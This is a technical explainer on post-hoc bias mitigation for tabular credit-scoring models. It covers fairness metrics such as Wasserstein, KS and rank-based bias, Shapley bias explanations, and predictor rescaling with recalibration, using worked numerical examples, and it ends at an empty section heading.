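# Post-hoc bias mitigation for tabular classifiers: rebalancing, predictor rescaling and optimal transport projection

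## What post-hoc bias mitigation does

Post-hoc bias mitigation adjusts a machine-learning model after training so that its scores differ less between demographic groups. Most of the work concerns classifiers on tabular data, which take a row of facts about a person and return a number that someone uses to make a yes-or-no decision. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) lists recruitment, loan approval and health care among the fields where researchers have found biased systems. The example here is a lender's credit model.

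### The lender's table and its model

The lender has a table of past borrowers, with one row for each. Most columns are predictors, the facts the lender wants to use to forecast repayment, such as weekly hours of work, missed payments, income and existing debt. One column is the outcome label, Y, which is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. The lender also has a group label, G, which records a protected attribute such as sex or race and may be kept in a separate file. The survey *Bias Mitigation Methods* defines protected attributes as features that separate groups with historically different levels of privilege but an equal claim to fair treatment. It takes the usual list of these attributes from two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

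A training algorithm produces a model from the predictors and Y. For a new applicant with predictors x, the model returns a raw score f(x) on the log-odds scale, which can be any number. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) converts this score to a probability of repayment, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 3 becomes about 0.95. The lender picks a decision threshold and approves everyone whose probability exceeds it. The base model is the trained model before any adjustment.

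The base model is often an ensemble of boosted trees. A decision tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no tests ("more than 30 hours a week?", "any missed payment?") that ends in a leaf, and each leaf holds a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to reduce the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. The raw score is the sum of all the trees, f(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x), where m can reach a thousand. Each tree's output changes in steps, so a small change in an input such as income usually leaves the score unchanged but occasionally makes it jump. This matters for bias mitigation because the most convenient optimisation methods need a score that changes smoothly with whatever they are adjusting.

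Boosted trees are popular because they perform well. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared them with neural networks after an extensive search over settings for both, and found that the tree-based models performed better on medium-sized tables, even without counting the networks' slower training. Tabular foundation models have since taken the lead and now top the TabArena and BeyondArena benchmarks. Developers train these models in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables, and the models predict on a new table from labelled examples supplied as context. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, but still describes boosted trees as highly competitive across a wide range of tabular problems. Trees therefore remain a sensible base model to study, though a mitigation method that works only on trees is less widely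 useful than it would have been in 2022.

### How a gap arises without a group column

Suppose the lender's model uses two predictors only, whether an applicant works full time and whether the applicant has missed a payment, and that sex is not among its inputs. Suppose also that 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants work full time, while 20% of each sex have missed a payment, with no link between missed payments and hours. A single tree with two tests could give these scores:

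| Applicant | Raw score | Probability | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, no missed payment | 3 | 0.95 | 64% | 32% |
| Full time, missed payment | 1 | 0.73 | 16% | 8% |
| Part time, no missed payment | 1 | 0.73 | 16% | 48% |
| Part time, missed payment | 0 | 0.50 | 4% | 12% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the lender approves 64% of men and 32% of women, a gap of 32 points. With a threshold of 0.6, it approves 96% of men and 88% of women, a gap of 8 points. These gaps occur even though two applicants with the same row always get the same score, whatever their sex. Weekly hours act as a proxy, which is a predictor that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. The model never had a column for sex, so the lender cannot fix the gaps by deleting one.

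Partnership on AI's *Requirement 2*, written about criminal justice, makes a stronger claim, that virtually all statistical predictions in such complex settings will be biased, even if the data are accurate and exclude race, unless someone takes specific steps to prevent it. It attributes this to omitted variable bias, which occurs when the training data lack some of the causes of the outcome. The same can happen in credit scoring. If local layoffs both cut people's hours and cause defaults, but the table has no column for layoffs, the trained model will attribute part of the effect of layoffs to weekly hours. A woman who works part time to look after a child, in a household with a steady income, will then get a lower score for a risk she does not have.

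A gap in approval rates can also reflect a real difference between the groups. If part-time workers do repay less often, the scores above are accurate and the approval rates still differ. Most of the methods below aim for statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group regardless of Y. Das and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where statistical parity requires equal admission rates even if one group is on average better qualified. Other standards use Y. Equality of odds, for example, requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance in either group. A lender who aims for statistical parity should therefore expect to lose some predictive performance whenever the groups' true repayment rates differ, and needs to know how much is lost with each reduction in the gap.

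### Data, training or trained model

*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of bias mitigation methods over the past 15 years. These methods are usually sorted by the stage at which they intervene.

Pre-processing changes the training data. The lender might give more weight to some combinations of group and outcome, so that women who repaid count for more, or might change the labels. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), which opens with the example of a bank's loan-repayment model, presents a measure of bias in the training data and an algorithm to reduce it. In-processing changes the training, typically by imposing a fairness constraint or adding a penalty to the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. Post-processing, or post-hoc mitigation, leaves the trained model as it is and changes its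 outputs.

Das and colleagues examined 204 GitHub repositories that use one of 13 fairness software libraries and found that in-processing was the most common approach. The sample includes learning exercises as well as applied projects, so it is better evidence of what programmers try out than of what lenders use. Das and colleagues see post-processing as useful when the training data are unavailable or the developer has no access to the training phase, which is common when a firm buys its model from outside. Tabular foundation models create a similar situation, because a lender who uses one as supplied has no training run of its own to which it could add a fairness penalty.

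Many older post-processing techniques alter decisions directly. Some flip approvals and refusals at random until the rates match, and others learn a probability of changing each decision. Two applicants with identical files can then receive different answers, which a lender would find hard to defend. The methods covered here adjust the score instead, and the adjusted score is a fixed function of the applicant's predictors.

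Even a lender with full control of its own training has reasons to wait until afterwards. Nobody knows in advance how much performance a given reduction in bias will cost, so the lender wants to see a range of candidates before choosing. One common way to generate them is to minimise

loss + ω × bias,

where the loss measures prediction error and ω ≥ 0 sets the price of bias. At ω = 0 only prediction counts; as ω grows, the solution moves towards smaller gaps and, as a rule, larger errors. The candidates worth keeping form the frontier, the set of adjusted models for which no other candidate has both less bias and better performance. If bias enters during training, each value of ω requires another training run, and a search over training settings (the depth of the trees, say) needs a run for every setting. A post-hoc method trains the base model once. In the cheapest cases the lender can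 store the base model's output for everyone in the table and try thousands of adjustments on the stored numbers.

Correcting the whole range of scores is also safer than correcting for a single threshold, because lenders often set the threshold after the model is built and move it when funding costs or their appetite for risk change. In the example above, suppose the lender raises the score of part-time applicants with a missed payment from 0.50 to 0.65. At a threshold of 0.6, everyone now passes and the gap is zero, but at 0.9 the gap is still 32 points. Post-hoc methods of this kind can correct the whole range because they work on the scores.

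A post-hoc method can search only the models that its adjustments can produce from the base model. If a better compromise between bias and performance lies outside that set, the method will not find it.

### Five requirements

Franks, Miroshnikov and Kotsiopoulos (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, set five requirements for a method that a regulated lender could use. These include that the adjusted model must be group-blind, meaning that it scores people without using their group label, mainly because the law limits the use of that label in decisions. The developer still needs the label while learning the adjustment, because the gap can't be measured without it. The method should also produce a whole frontier with little computation and apply to many types of model, smooth or not.

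These three requirements overlap closely with an earlier list from a separate project, *FRAPPÉ* (2023), which trains a small correction module on top of a finished model. *FRAPPÉ* requires the module to work with any pre-trained model that outputs scores, allow a tunable trade-off between fairness and error, and need no group label at prediction time. Franks and colleagues add explainability and a measure of bias that covers many thresholds at once.

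The threshold requirement follows from the lender's table, where the gap was 32 points, 8 points or zero depending on the threshold. A correction like the one above, which closes the gap at only one threshold, would score well on a measure taken at that threshold. Franks and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions of scores in the two groups.

Explainability is included because regulation often requires firms to explain what drove a consequential decision. If a lender makes its model fairer but can no longer say why it refused an applicant, it has a new compliance problem. Franks and colleagues use the term in a narrow, practical sense, to mean that the tools used to explain the base model, mainly Shapley values, should apply directly and quickly to the adjusted one.

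### The Shapley value, with two predictors

A Shapley value divides a model's score for one person among the predictors. To compute it, we start from the average score over all applicants. We then reveal the person's predictors one at a time, filling in the hidden ones from the rest of the table, and record how much the average changes each time. A predictor's Shapley value is the mean of its changes over every possible order of revealing the predictors (two orders if there are two predictors).

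A part-time applicant with no missed payment has a raw score of 1. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 60% of all applicants work full time and the average raw score is 1.88. If hours are revealed first, setting applicants to part time lowers the average to 0.80 (−1.08), and revealing the clean payment record then raises it to 1 (+0.20). If payments are revealed first, the average rises to 2.20 (+0.32), and revealing the hours then lowers it to 1 (−1.20). The Shapley value of each predictor is the mean of its two changes, which is −1.14 for hours and +0.26 for payments. These add up to −0.88, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The order matters because the two predictors interact in this model, where a clean record adds two points to a full-time worker's score and one point to a part-time worker's.

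The same arithmetic for all four kinds of applicant gives men an average raw score of 2.24 and women 1.52. The whole difference of 0.72 comes from weekly hours, which contribute +0.36 on average for men and −0.36 for women. Missed payments contribute zero on average in both groups.

Calculating Shapley values on real tables can take a lot of computation because the number of subsets of predictors to consider doubles with each added predictor. With 12 predictors there are 4,096 subsets, and with 20 there are over a million, although special algorithms for trees avoid most of the work. Shapley values are also linear in the model, so adding two models adds their Shapley values, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant. When an adjusted model is a weighted sum of pieces whose Shapley values the lender has already computed, the lender can explain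 it with a few multiplications per person.

### Three ways to change a score

The methods differ in which part of the calculation they alter and in their free parameters, the numbers that can be tuned to adjust the base model. Predictor rescaling changes the inputs, for instance by pulling every applicant's weekly hours towards the average before they enter the base model. Rebalancing instead reweights parts of the output, such as individual trees or the contributions of single predictors. For example, halving everyone's contribution from hours would halve the 0.72 gap in average raw score. Optimal transport projection replaces the whole score function. It first uses the group label to shift each group's scores onto a common distribution, then trains a new model to reproduce those repaired scores from the predictors alone.

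## Measuring bias and performance across thresholds

To compare adjusted models, the lender needs one number for how far apart the groups' scores are and another for how well the scores predict repayment. The choice of measures matters because some improve when a model shrinks its scores but still ranks applicants in the same order.

### The gap at one threshold

Let group 0 be the historically advantaged group (men, in the lender's table) and group 1 the protected group. Write F₀(t) for the share of group 0 with a score of t or less, and F₁(t) for the same share of group 1. A lender who approves every score above t approves a share 1 − F₀(t) of group 0 and 1 − F₁(t) of group 1. The departure from statistical parity at t is

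gap(t) = F₁(t) − F₀(t),

which is positive when the lender approves group 0 more often. The adverse impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides them:

AIR(t) = (1 − F₁(t)) / (1 − F₀(t)).

A ratio of 1 means parity. In the lender's table, the ratio is 0.50 at a threshold of 0.9 (32% of women against 64% of men) and 0.92 at a threshold of 0.6.

A model can satisfy demographic parity at one threshold but not at another. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) therefore proposes a stricter standard, strong demographic parity, which requires the score to be statistically independent of the group, so that all groups have the same positive prediction rate at every threshold. Few useful models meet this standard, so the lender needs to measure how far a model falls short of it.

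### Adding up the gaps

Two common measures summarise the gap over all thresholds:

Wasserstein bias = ∫ |gap(t)| dt

KS bias = the largest value of |gap(t)| at any t.

In the lender's table, the gap is 32 percentage points for raw-score thresholds between 1 and 3, 8 points between 0 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The Wasserstein bias of the raw score is therefore 0.32 × 2 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.72. On the probability scale, the same calculation gives about 0.089. Since probabilities run from 0 to 1, a lender who picked a probability threshold uniformly at random would see an average gap of about 8.9 points. The KS bias is 0.32 on either scale.

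The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If there are equal numbers of men and women, we can pair each woman with a man and move her score to his. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average absolute change in score across all such pairings.

This equals the integral of the gap, which we can show by adding up the movement threshold by threshold. A score moving from a to b crosses every threshold between them, so the length of its move is the length of the stretch of thresholds it crosses. The average move is therefore the share of women whose scores cross t, integrated over all t. After the moves, the women's approval rate at t must match the men's, so at least a share |gap(t)| of women must have crossed t. The average move under any pairing is therefore at least ∫ |gap(t)| dt. Pairing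 by rank (the lowest-scoring woman with the lowest-scoring man, and so on up) achieves this minimum because it never moves one woman up across a threshold and another down across the same one.

Pairing by rank gives a second formula, ∫ |Q₀(p) − Q₁(p)| dp over p from 0 to 1, where Qₖ(p) is the score below which a share p of group k falls. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) use the fact that the two formulas are equal to connect a distance between score distributions with the approval rates that regulators look at.

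### Which group the gap favours

Both measures discard the sign of the gap. Miroshnikov and colleagues restore it by splitting Wasserstein bias into positive and negative parts. Positive bias is the integral of |gap(t)| over the thresholds at which group 0 does better, and negative bias is the integral over those at which group 1 does better. Their sum is the Wasserstein bias, and positive minus negative bias is the difference between the groups' average scores.

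In the lender's table, men do at least as well as women at every threshold, so all the bias is positive. The Wasserstein bias of 0.72 therefore equals the difference in average raw score that the Shapley values divided up earlier.

Separating positive from negative bias matters when the gap between groups changes sign across thresholds. Suppose both groups' scores are normal with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The average scores are equal, so comparing averages shows no bias. But positive and negative bias are each about 0.40, and the Wasserstein bias is about 0.80. Group 1 has more very low scores and more very high ones, so a lender who approves nearly everyone favours group 0, while a very selective lender favours group 1. The companion paper *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*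 (2021) notes that regulation might require some firms to reduce only positive bias.

### An example with two predictors

For the rest of the comparison it helps to have a model simple enough to work out by hand. Take two groups of equal size and two predictors. X₁ is normal with mean 1 in group 0 and mean 0 in group 1. X₂ is normal with mean 0 in both groups. All variances are 1, and the predictors are independent within each group. The base model's raw score is

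f(x) = x₁ + x₂.

The scores are then normal with variance 2 in both groups and a mean of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. One distribution is the other shifted by 1, so every rank-matched pair is 1 apart and the Wasserstein bias is 1. The gap in approval rates is widest halfway between the means, at t = 0.5, where the lender approves 64% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. The KS bias is the size of this gap, 2Φ(1/(2√2)) − 1 ≈ 0.28, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

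This example also shows that differences and ratios can lead to different conclusions about bias. At t = −1 the approval rates are 92% and 76%, and at t = 2 they are 24% and 8%. The gap is 16 points at both thresholds, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.83 at the lower one and 0.33 at the higher one. A lender who approves few applicants can therefore have a modest gap and a very low ratio.

Halving every score changes the group means to 0.5 and 0 and reduces the Wasserstein bias to 0.5. The KS bias is still 0.28, with the widest gap now at t = 0.25. The applicants' ranking is unchanged, so a lender who approves the top 30% approves the same people as before. In general, multiplying the scores by a positive number multiplies the Wasserstein bias of the raw score by that number, while strictly increasing transformations do not change the KS bias. Converting the scores to probabilities does not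 remove this dependence on scale, since halving the scores still reduces the Wasserstein bias of the probabilities from 0.175 to 0.111.

Halving the scores changes decisions if the lender keeps the old threshold. With a threshold of 1 on the raw scores, the lender approved 50% of group 0 and 24% of group 1. With the same threshold on the halved scores, it approves only 24% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 26 to 16 percentage points, but the adverse impact ratio worsens from 0.48 to 0.33.

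### Values or ranks

Researchers disagree about whether halving the scores should count as a reduction in bias. Miroshnikov and colleagues think a bias measure should respond to such changes, because many financial firms use the score itself, not only a yes-or-no cutoff. If a lender sets interest rates from the score, halving the scores brings the two groups' rates closer together. They also want a measure that responds smoothly to small shifts in the scores. If everyone in group 0 had one score and everyone in group 1 had a score 0.001 lower, the KS bias would be 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein bias would be 0.001.

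Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, argue the opposite in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023). They point out that a firm could hide bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the gap between groups is small and squeezing the parts where it is large, without improving any disadvantaged applicant's rank. They also object that a logistic regression's raw score and its probability have different Wasserstein biases, even though they express the same assessment of risk and would probably lead to the same treatment.

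Their alternative weights each threshold by how many people score there:

rank-based bias = the average of |gap(t)| when t is the score of a randomly chosen applicant.

This is the gap we would expect if we picked an applicant at random and approved everyone who scored higher. For continuous scores, it equals the Wasserstein bias after we replace each score with its percentile rank in the whole population. It is about 0.19 in the two-predictor example, both before and after halving.

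Boosted trees produce only finitely many distinct scores, so ties are common, and Franks and colleagues extend the percentile result to cover them. In the lender's table, 44% of applicants have a probability of 0.73, where the gap is 0.32, and 8% have a probability of 0.50, where the gap is 0.08. The remaining 48% share the highest probability, and the gap there is zero because nobody scores above it. The rank-based bias is therefore 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15, while the Wasserstein bias for the same probabilities is 0.089. The rank-based bias is larger because it gives more weight to thresholds shared by many applicants, such as 0.73, where the gap is wide.

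The choice of threshold weights can change which income group shows more bias. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on UCI Adult, a table of about 32,500 people, to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. They measured bias against women separately among high earners and low earners, which tests equality of odds instead of statistical parity. The bias was larger among high earners when all thresholds were weighted equally (0.161 against 0.118), but larger among low earners when thresholds were weighted by population (0.164 against 0.107). Most people in the table have low scores, which equal weighting largely fails to reflect.

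They also split their measure by direction. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, a logistic regression that included sex had a bias of 0.083 among good borrowers, 99% of it against women. After they removed sex from the inputs, the bias was 0.048, 93% of it in favour of women. The second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.32), so the reversal may not be real, but an unsigned measure would have shown only the decrease in bias.

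We think the choice of measure should depend on how the score is used. A lender who prices loans by score has reason to care about the score values, while one who approves a fixed share of applicants needs only the ranks. Wasserstein, KS and rank-based bias are all zero exactly when the two groups have the same score distribution. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), for instance, defines demographic parity as a KS distance of zero. The measures differ in how much they fall when the distributions move closer together but remain unequal.

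Franks and colleagues put most of these measures into one family. They assign a weight to each threshold and a penalty to each pair of values F₀(t) and F₁(t), then take the weighted average of the penalties. Equal weights on the probability scale and the penalty |gap(t)| give Wasserstein bias. Population weights give the rank-based version, and squaring the gap makes large gaps count more. A lender that knows its threshold will fall between 0.6 and 0.9 can put all the weight on that range.

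### Two measures of performance

Cross-entropy measures how good the probabilities are. If the model gives person i a probability pᵢ, and Yᵢ is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not, the cross-entropy over n people is

−(1/n) Σ [Yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Lower cross-entropy is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. If a model gives a borrower a 0.95 probability of repaying, the borrower adds about 0.05 to the sum by repaying and about 3.0 by defaulting. A model that gives everyone 0.5 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

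AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The ROC curve plots the approval rate among borrowers who repaid against the approval rate among those who did not as the threshold moves. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) describes AUC as a one-number summary of this curve.

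Comparing AUC between groups can miss unfairness. For example, adding a constant to every man's score leaves the AUC within each group unchanged, however unfair the result. Becker and colleagues found this weakness when examining COMPAS, a score US courts have used to predict reoffending. The ROC curves for Black and white defendants differed by only 0.016 on average. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to get a favourable classification, by an average of 16 percentage points across thresholds.

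### Why the measures come in pairs

Suppose that the raw score in the two-predictor example is the true log-odds of repayment. Halving it then has these effects:

| Measure | Original score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein bias of the raw score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| KS bias | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rank-based bias | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.516 | 0.550 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If the lender judges models by Wasserstein bias and AUC, halving the scores appears to remove half the bias with no loss of performance. Dividing them by 100 appears to remove 99% of it. A search over adjusted models using these two metrics would quickly settle on shrinking the scores.

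The opposite mismatch pairs KS bias with cross-entropy. Halving the scores then raises the loss without improving fairness, so a search isn't rewarded for shrinking them, but the comparison between models is still distorted. Two models with identical rankings, and so identical KS bias, can have very different losses just because one model's probabilities are poorly scaled. The lender could correct that scale afterwards without changing the ranking.

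The 2021 companion paper therefore calls a bias measure and a performance measure compatible if strictly increasing transformations of the score can change both or neither. Cross-entropy is compatible with Wasserstein bias because these transformations can change both, and AUC is compatible with KS bias because they change neither. Franks and colleagues report results for both pairs.

Compatibility means that shrinking the scores worsens measured performance, but a method can still lower bias this way. In the table, halving the scores reduces Wasserstein bias by 0.50 and raises cross-entropy by only 0.034. A method that does well on this pair may therefore do so partly by shrinking the scores. The AUC and KS pair is a useful check because a method can lower KS bias only by changing how some applicants rank against others.

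### The frontier and the price of bias

Let θ stand for the free parameters of a mitigation method, L(θ) for the loss of the adjusted model and B(θ) for its bias. For any bias limit b, the lender would like the model with the smallest loss among those with B(θ) ≤ b. Letting b run from zero upwards traces the frontier of that method. In practice, it is often easier to take the earlier sum of loss and ω times bias, L(θ) + ω B(θ), known as the penalised objective, and minimise it for many values of ω. (When the search uses gradient descent, B has to be a smoothed estimate, because the share of people above a threshold changes in jumps.)

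The simplest illustration is to multiply the base score by a single free parameter c. Compare c = 1, c = 0.5 and c = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 0.5. Their Wasserstein biases are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their cross-entropies are 0.516, 0.550 and 0.693. The penalised objective is then 0.516 + ω for the base model, 0.550 + 0.5ω for the halved score and 0.693 for the constant. The base model minimises this objective when ω is below about 0.07, the halved score when ω is between about 0.07 and 0.29, and the constant when ω is higher. Each switch happens when ω exceeds the extra cross-entropy per unit of bias removed. If c can take any value between 0 and 1, the solution moves continuously along the frontier as ω grows.

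On a chart with bias on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical, models with the same value of the penalised objective lie on a straight line with slope −ω. The model that minimises the objective is the last candidate this line touches as it moves down and to the left. A small ω makes the line nearly flat, which favours models with low loss, while a large ω makes it steep, which favours models with low bias.

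No value of ω can select a candidate that lies above the straight line joining its neighbours on the frontier. For example, a fourth candidate with a bias of 0.25 and a loss of 0.65 would belong on the frontier, because none of the other three beats it on both counts. But the line joining its neighbours, the halved score and the constant, has a loss of only 0.62 at that level of bias, so no value of ω would select the fourth candidate.

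Taking the convex envelope removes such candidates. The envelope is the lower-left edge of the smallest convex shape that contains every point on the chart. Franks and colleagues compute it from the test results of all the models that a method produces, and discard every model that is not on it.

One justification for the envelope is that a lender could reach any point on a straight segment by tossing a weighted coin for each applicant to choose between the models at its two ends. The expected loss would lie on the segment, and the bias would be no higher. But a lender who has ruled out random decisions cannot do this, and might well prefer the fourth candidate to either of its neighbours. The 2021 companion paper mentions a looser outline, the α-shape, which can follow a dent.

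A plotted frontier can also be worse than the best a method can achieve. The penalised objective is generally not convex in θ, so a search may stop at a local minimum and miss a better model in the same family. This risk grows with the number of free parameters when the search works by trial and error.

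## Predictor rescaling: changing what the model is fed

Predictor rescaling edits each applicant's data before the base model scores it, for instance by moving everyone's weekly hours part of the way towards the average. Differences in hours then count for less, and the gap they cause shrinks. The method comes from *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*, which builds an adjusted model of the form

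adjusted score = C( f( T₁(x₁), …, Tₘ(xₘ), remaining predictors ) ).

Here f is the base model, each T changes one predictor, and C corrects the scale of the output. A US patent application, *Computing System and Method for Creating a Data Science Model* (2022), also describes replacing selected inputs of a trained model with transformed ones.

The adjusted model is group-blind because it applies the same transformations to every applicant, but choosing those transformations requires group labels. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who developed the method at the US lender Discover, describe a compliance office that holds estimated group labels but may not share them with the rest of the firm. The office can do the post-processing itself, provided that the resulting model uses only the predictors.

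### Finding the predictors that carry the bias

Rescaling adds at least one free parameter for each predictor it touches, and the search for good settings works best with few parameters. The lender therefore first ranks the predictors by how much each contributes to the bias, using a quantity called a bias explanation. To compute it for weekly hours, the lender takes the Shapley value of hours for every applicant, separates these values by group, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. Like the bias of the score, this distance has a positive part, which favours group 0, and a negative part, which favours group 1.

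In the lender's table of full-time and part-time applicants, the bias explanation of hours is 0.72, all of it positive. For missed payments it is 0.064, half positive and half negative, even though 20% of each sex have missed a payment. The 0.064 comes from the interaction between the two predictors. A clean record adds 0.36 to a full-time worker's score and 0.26 to a part-time worker's, while a missed payment subtracts 1.44 and 1.04. More men work full time, so men have more of both the highest and the lowest contributions from payment history.

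The two bias explanations add up to 0.78, but the model's bias is 0.72. An additive version divides the bias among the predictors by averaging how much each one adds to it across every possible order of adding them. Its signed contributions sum exactly to the model's bias, but it takes so much computation that the 2021 paper uses the simpler explanations in practice. These are enough because they only have to rank the predictors roughly correctly.

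Comparing the groups' raw data, predictor by predictor, would be even easier, but it can mislead because the model may give almost no weight to a predictor that differs greatly between the groups, or a lot of weight to one that barely differs. Suppose a tree adds a point for anyone who works more than 30 hours, and that every man works 30.1 hours and every woman 29.9. The groups' hours are nearly equal, but the tree gives every man one point more than every woman.

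Cheaper substitutes for the Shapley value have a blind spot of their own. One of them, partial dependence, fixes a predictor at a given value and averages the model's score over everyone's other data. The 2021 paper illustrates the problem with the model

f(x) = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. If x₃ is positive half the time, raising x₂ by one adds 5 to the score for half the applicants and subtracts 5 for the other half. The average effect is zero, so partial dependence attributes no bias to x₂, however much the groups differ on it. The paper's remedy is to measure the distance between groups separately for each combination of the other predictors and to average afterwards. The effect of x₂ then counts at its full size of 5.

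Using the explanations, the lender keeps the few predictors with the largest positive parts and the few with the largest negative parts. Even the predictors that favour the protected group turn out to be useful.

### Pulling values towards a reference point

The basic transformation is

T(t) = a(t − t*) + t*,

where t* is a reference point, such as the predictor's mean, and a is a free parameter. At a = 1 nothing changes. Between 0 and 1 the map compresses the predictor, and above 1 it pushes values away from t*. With a reference point of 35 hours and a = 0.5, an applicant who works 25 hours enters the model at 30 and one who works 45 enters at 40. This is the notation of Franks and colleagues. The 2021 paper writes the factor as 1/a, so its large values of a mean strong compression.

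As long as *a* is positive, applicants keep their order on each predictor. Hours worked may count for less relative to missed payments, but an applicant who works more hours than another still has the higher value after rescaling.

The map reduces bias because halving the spread of a predictor, like halving a score, halves the Wasserstein distance between the groups on it. In the two-predictor example, the score is x₁ + x₂ and only X₁ differs between groups. Setting a = 0.5 on X₁ reduces both the difference between the group means and the Wasserstein bias from 1 to 0.5. The variance of the score within each group falls from 2 to 1.25, and the KS bias falls from 0.28 to about 0.18. Halving the whole score left the KS bias unchanged, but compressing X₁ alone changes how applicants rank because it gives X₂, on which the groups are equal, relatively more influence.

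At a = 0 everyone has the same value of X₁ and the bias disappears. The 2021 paper proves more generally that compressing a set of predictors to a point removes the model's bias in the limit, if the model is continuous and the remaining predictors have the same joint distribution in both groups.

The choice of reference point, t*, matters more for boosted trees than for a linear score because trees are not continuous. Changing t* in a linear score only adds the same constant to everyone's score, but in a tree it determines which splits people cross as the lender compresses the predictor. The map never moves anyone from one side of t* to the other. If the tree splits at 30 hours and t* is also 30, the split separates the same people at a = 0.01 as at a = 1, and that part of the gap stays. The search can choose t* along with a, although the paper's experiments fix t* in advance, usually at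 the mean or median.

### Offsetting

Predictors that favour different groups partly cancel. The clearest demonstration is a synthetic dataset called M1, with five predictors and the true log-odds

2(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ − 24.5).

A low score is the favourable one in M1, as it would be for a predicted risk of default. Group 0 has the lower average score, by 2.0 on the log-odds scale, and this advantage is the sum of five contributions:

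| Predictor | Contribution to group 0's average advantage |
|---|---|
| X₁ | +1.0 |
| X₂ | −0.4 |
| X₃ | +1.6 |
| X₄ | +0.1 |
| X₅ | −0.3 |

If the lender compresses only X₁ and X₃, the two largest contributors, by the same factor a, group 0's average advantage becomes 2.6a − 0.6. It falls from 2.0 at a = 1 to zero at about a = 0.23. Below that value, X₂ and X₅ dominate, and at a = 0 group 1 has an average advantage of 0.6.

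The 2021 paper reports this experiment on a trained model, where total bias follows a U-shaped curve. At first, compression reduces positive bias while negative bias stays at zero. With further compression, positive bias approaches zero and negative bias grows. The Wasserstein bias need not reach zero at the bottom of the curve, because the groups also differ in the spread of some predictors.

The lender can therefore remove the average gap without discarding X₁ and X₃, by also rescaling the predictors that favour group 1. Halving X₁ and X₃ while doubling X₂ and X₅ gives contributions of +1.3, +0.1 and −1.4, which sum to zero. All five predictors still help to forecast the outcome, though with distorted weights.

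Offsetting works at the group level and may do little for an individual. If X₃ puts someone in group 1 at a disadvantage, a larger weight on X₂ helps them only if their own X₂ is favourable. The distributions can match even when the model gives some people in the protected group worse scores than before.

### Recalibrating the output

Editing the inputs means that the base model's scores no longer match the outcome rates in the real data it was trained on. The scores tend to bunch together after compression, so an applicant who used to get 0.90 might get 0.80 even though the actual chance of repayment for such people has not changed. The third step corrects this with a calibrating function C, which rescales each adjusted score without reversing the order of any two applicants.

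The general tool is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function that best fits a set of targets. Suppose three equally large sets of applicants have adjusted probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and repayment rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. A non-decreasing function can't match all three rates. The best fit by squared error assigns 0.2 to the first set and 0.45, the average of 0.5 and 0.4, to the other two.

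This averaging produces plateaus, where applicants with different scores become tied. The 2021 paper lists smoother alternatives: fitting a spline through points on the stepped function, a logistic regression of the outcome on the adjusted score, or a straight line on the log-odds scale that predicts the base model's raw score from the adjusted one. All its experiments use the straight line, which can alter only cross-entropy and Wasserstein bias as long as it slopes upwards.

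How much it alters them is easy to see in the two-predictor example, again taking the base score to be the true log-odds:

| Model | Wasserstein bias | KS bias | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.516 |
| Every score halved | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.550 |
| X₁ compressed, a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.538 |
| X₁ compressed, then recalibrated | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.536 |
| X₁ fixed at its mean, a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.616 |

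The fitted line has a slope of 1.24, so recalibration stretches the compressed scores. This undoes about a quarter of the reduction in Wasserstein bias and barely improves cross-entropy. On these two measures alone, recalibration looks like a poor trade-off.

When the lender recalibrates the halved score, the fitted slope is exactly 2, and this restores the base model. Shrinking all the scores therefore gains nothing in a search that recalibrates every candidate, which closes the loophole in Wasserstein bias described earlier. The reduction from 1.00 to 0.62 that remains after recalibration comes from reweighting the predictors.

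### Searching without gradients

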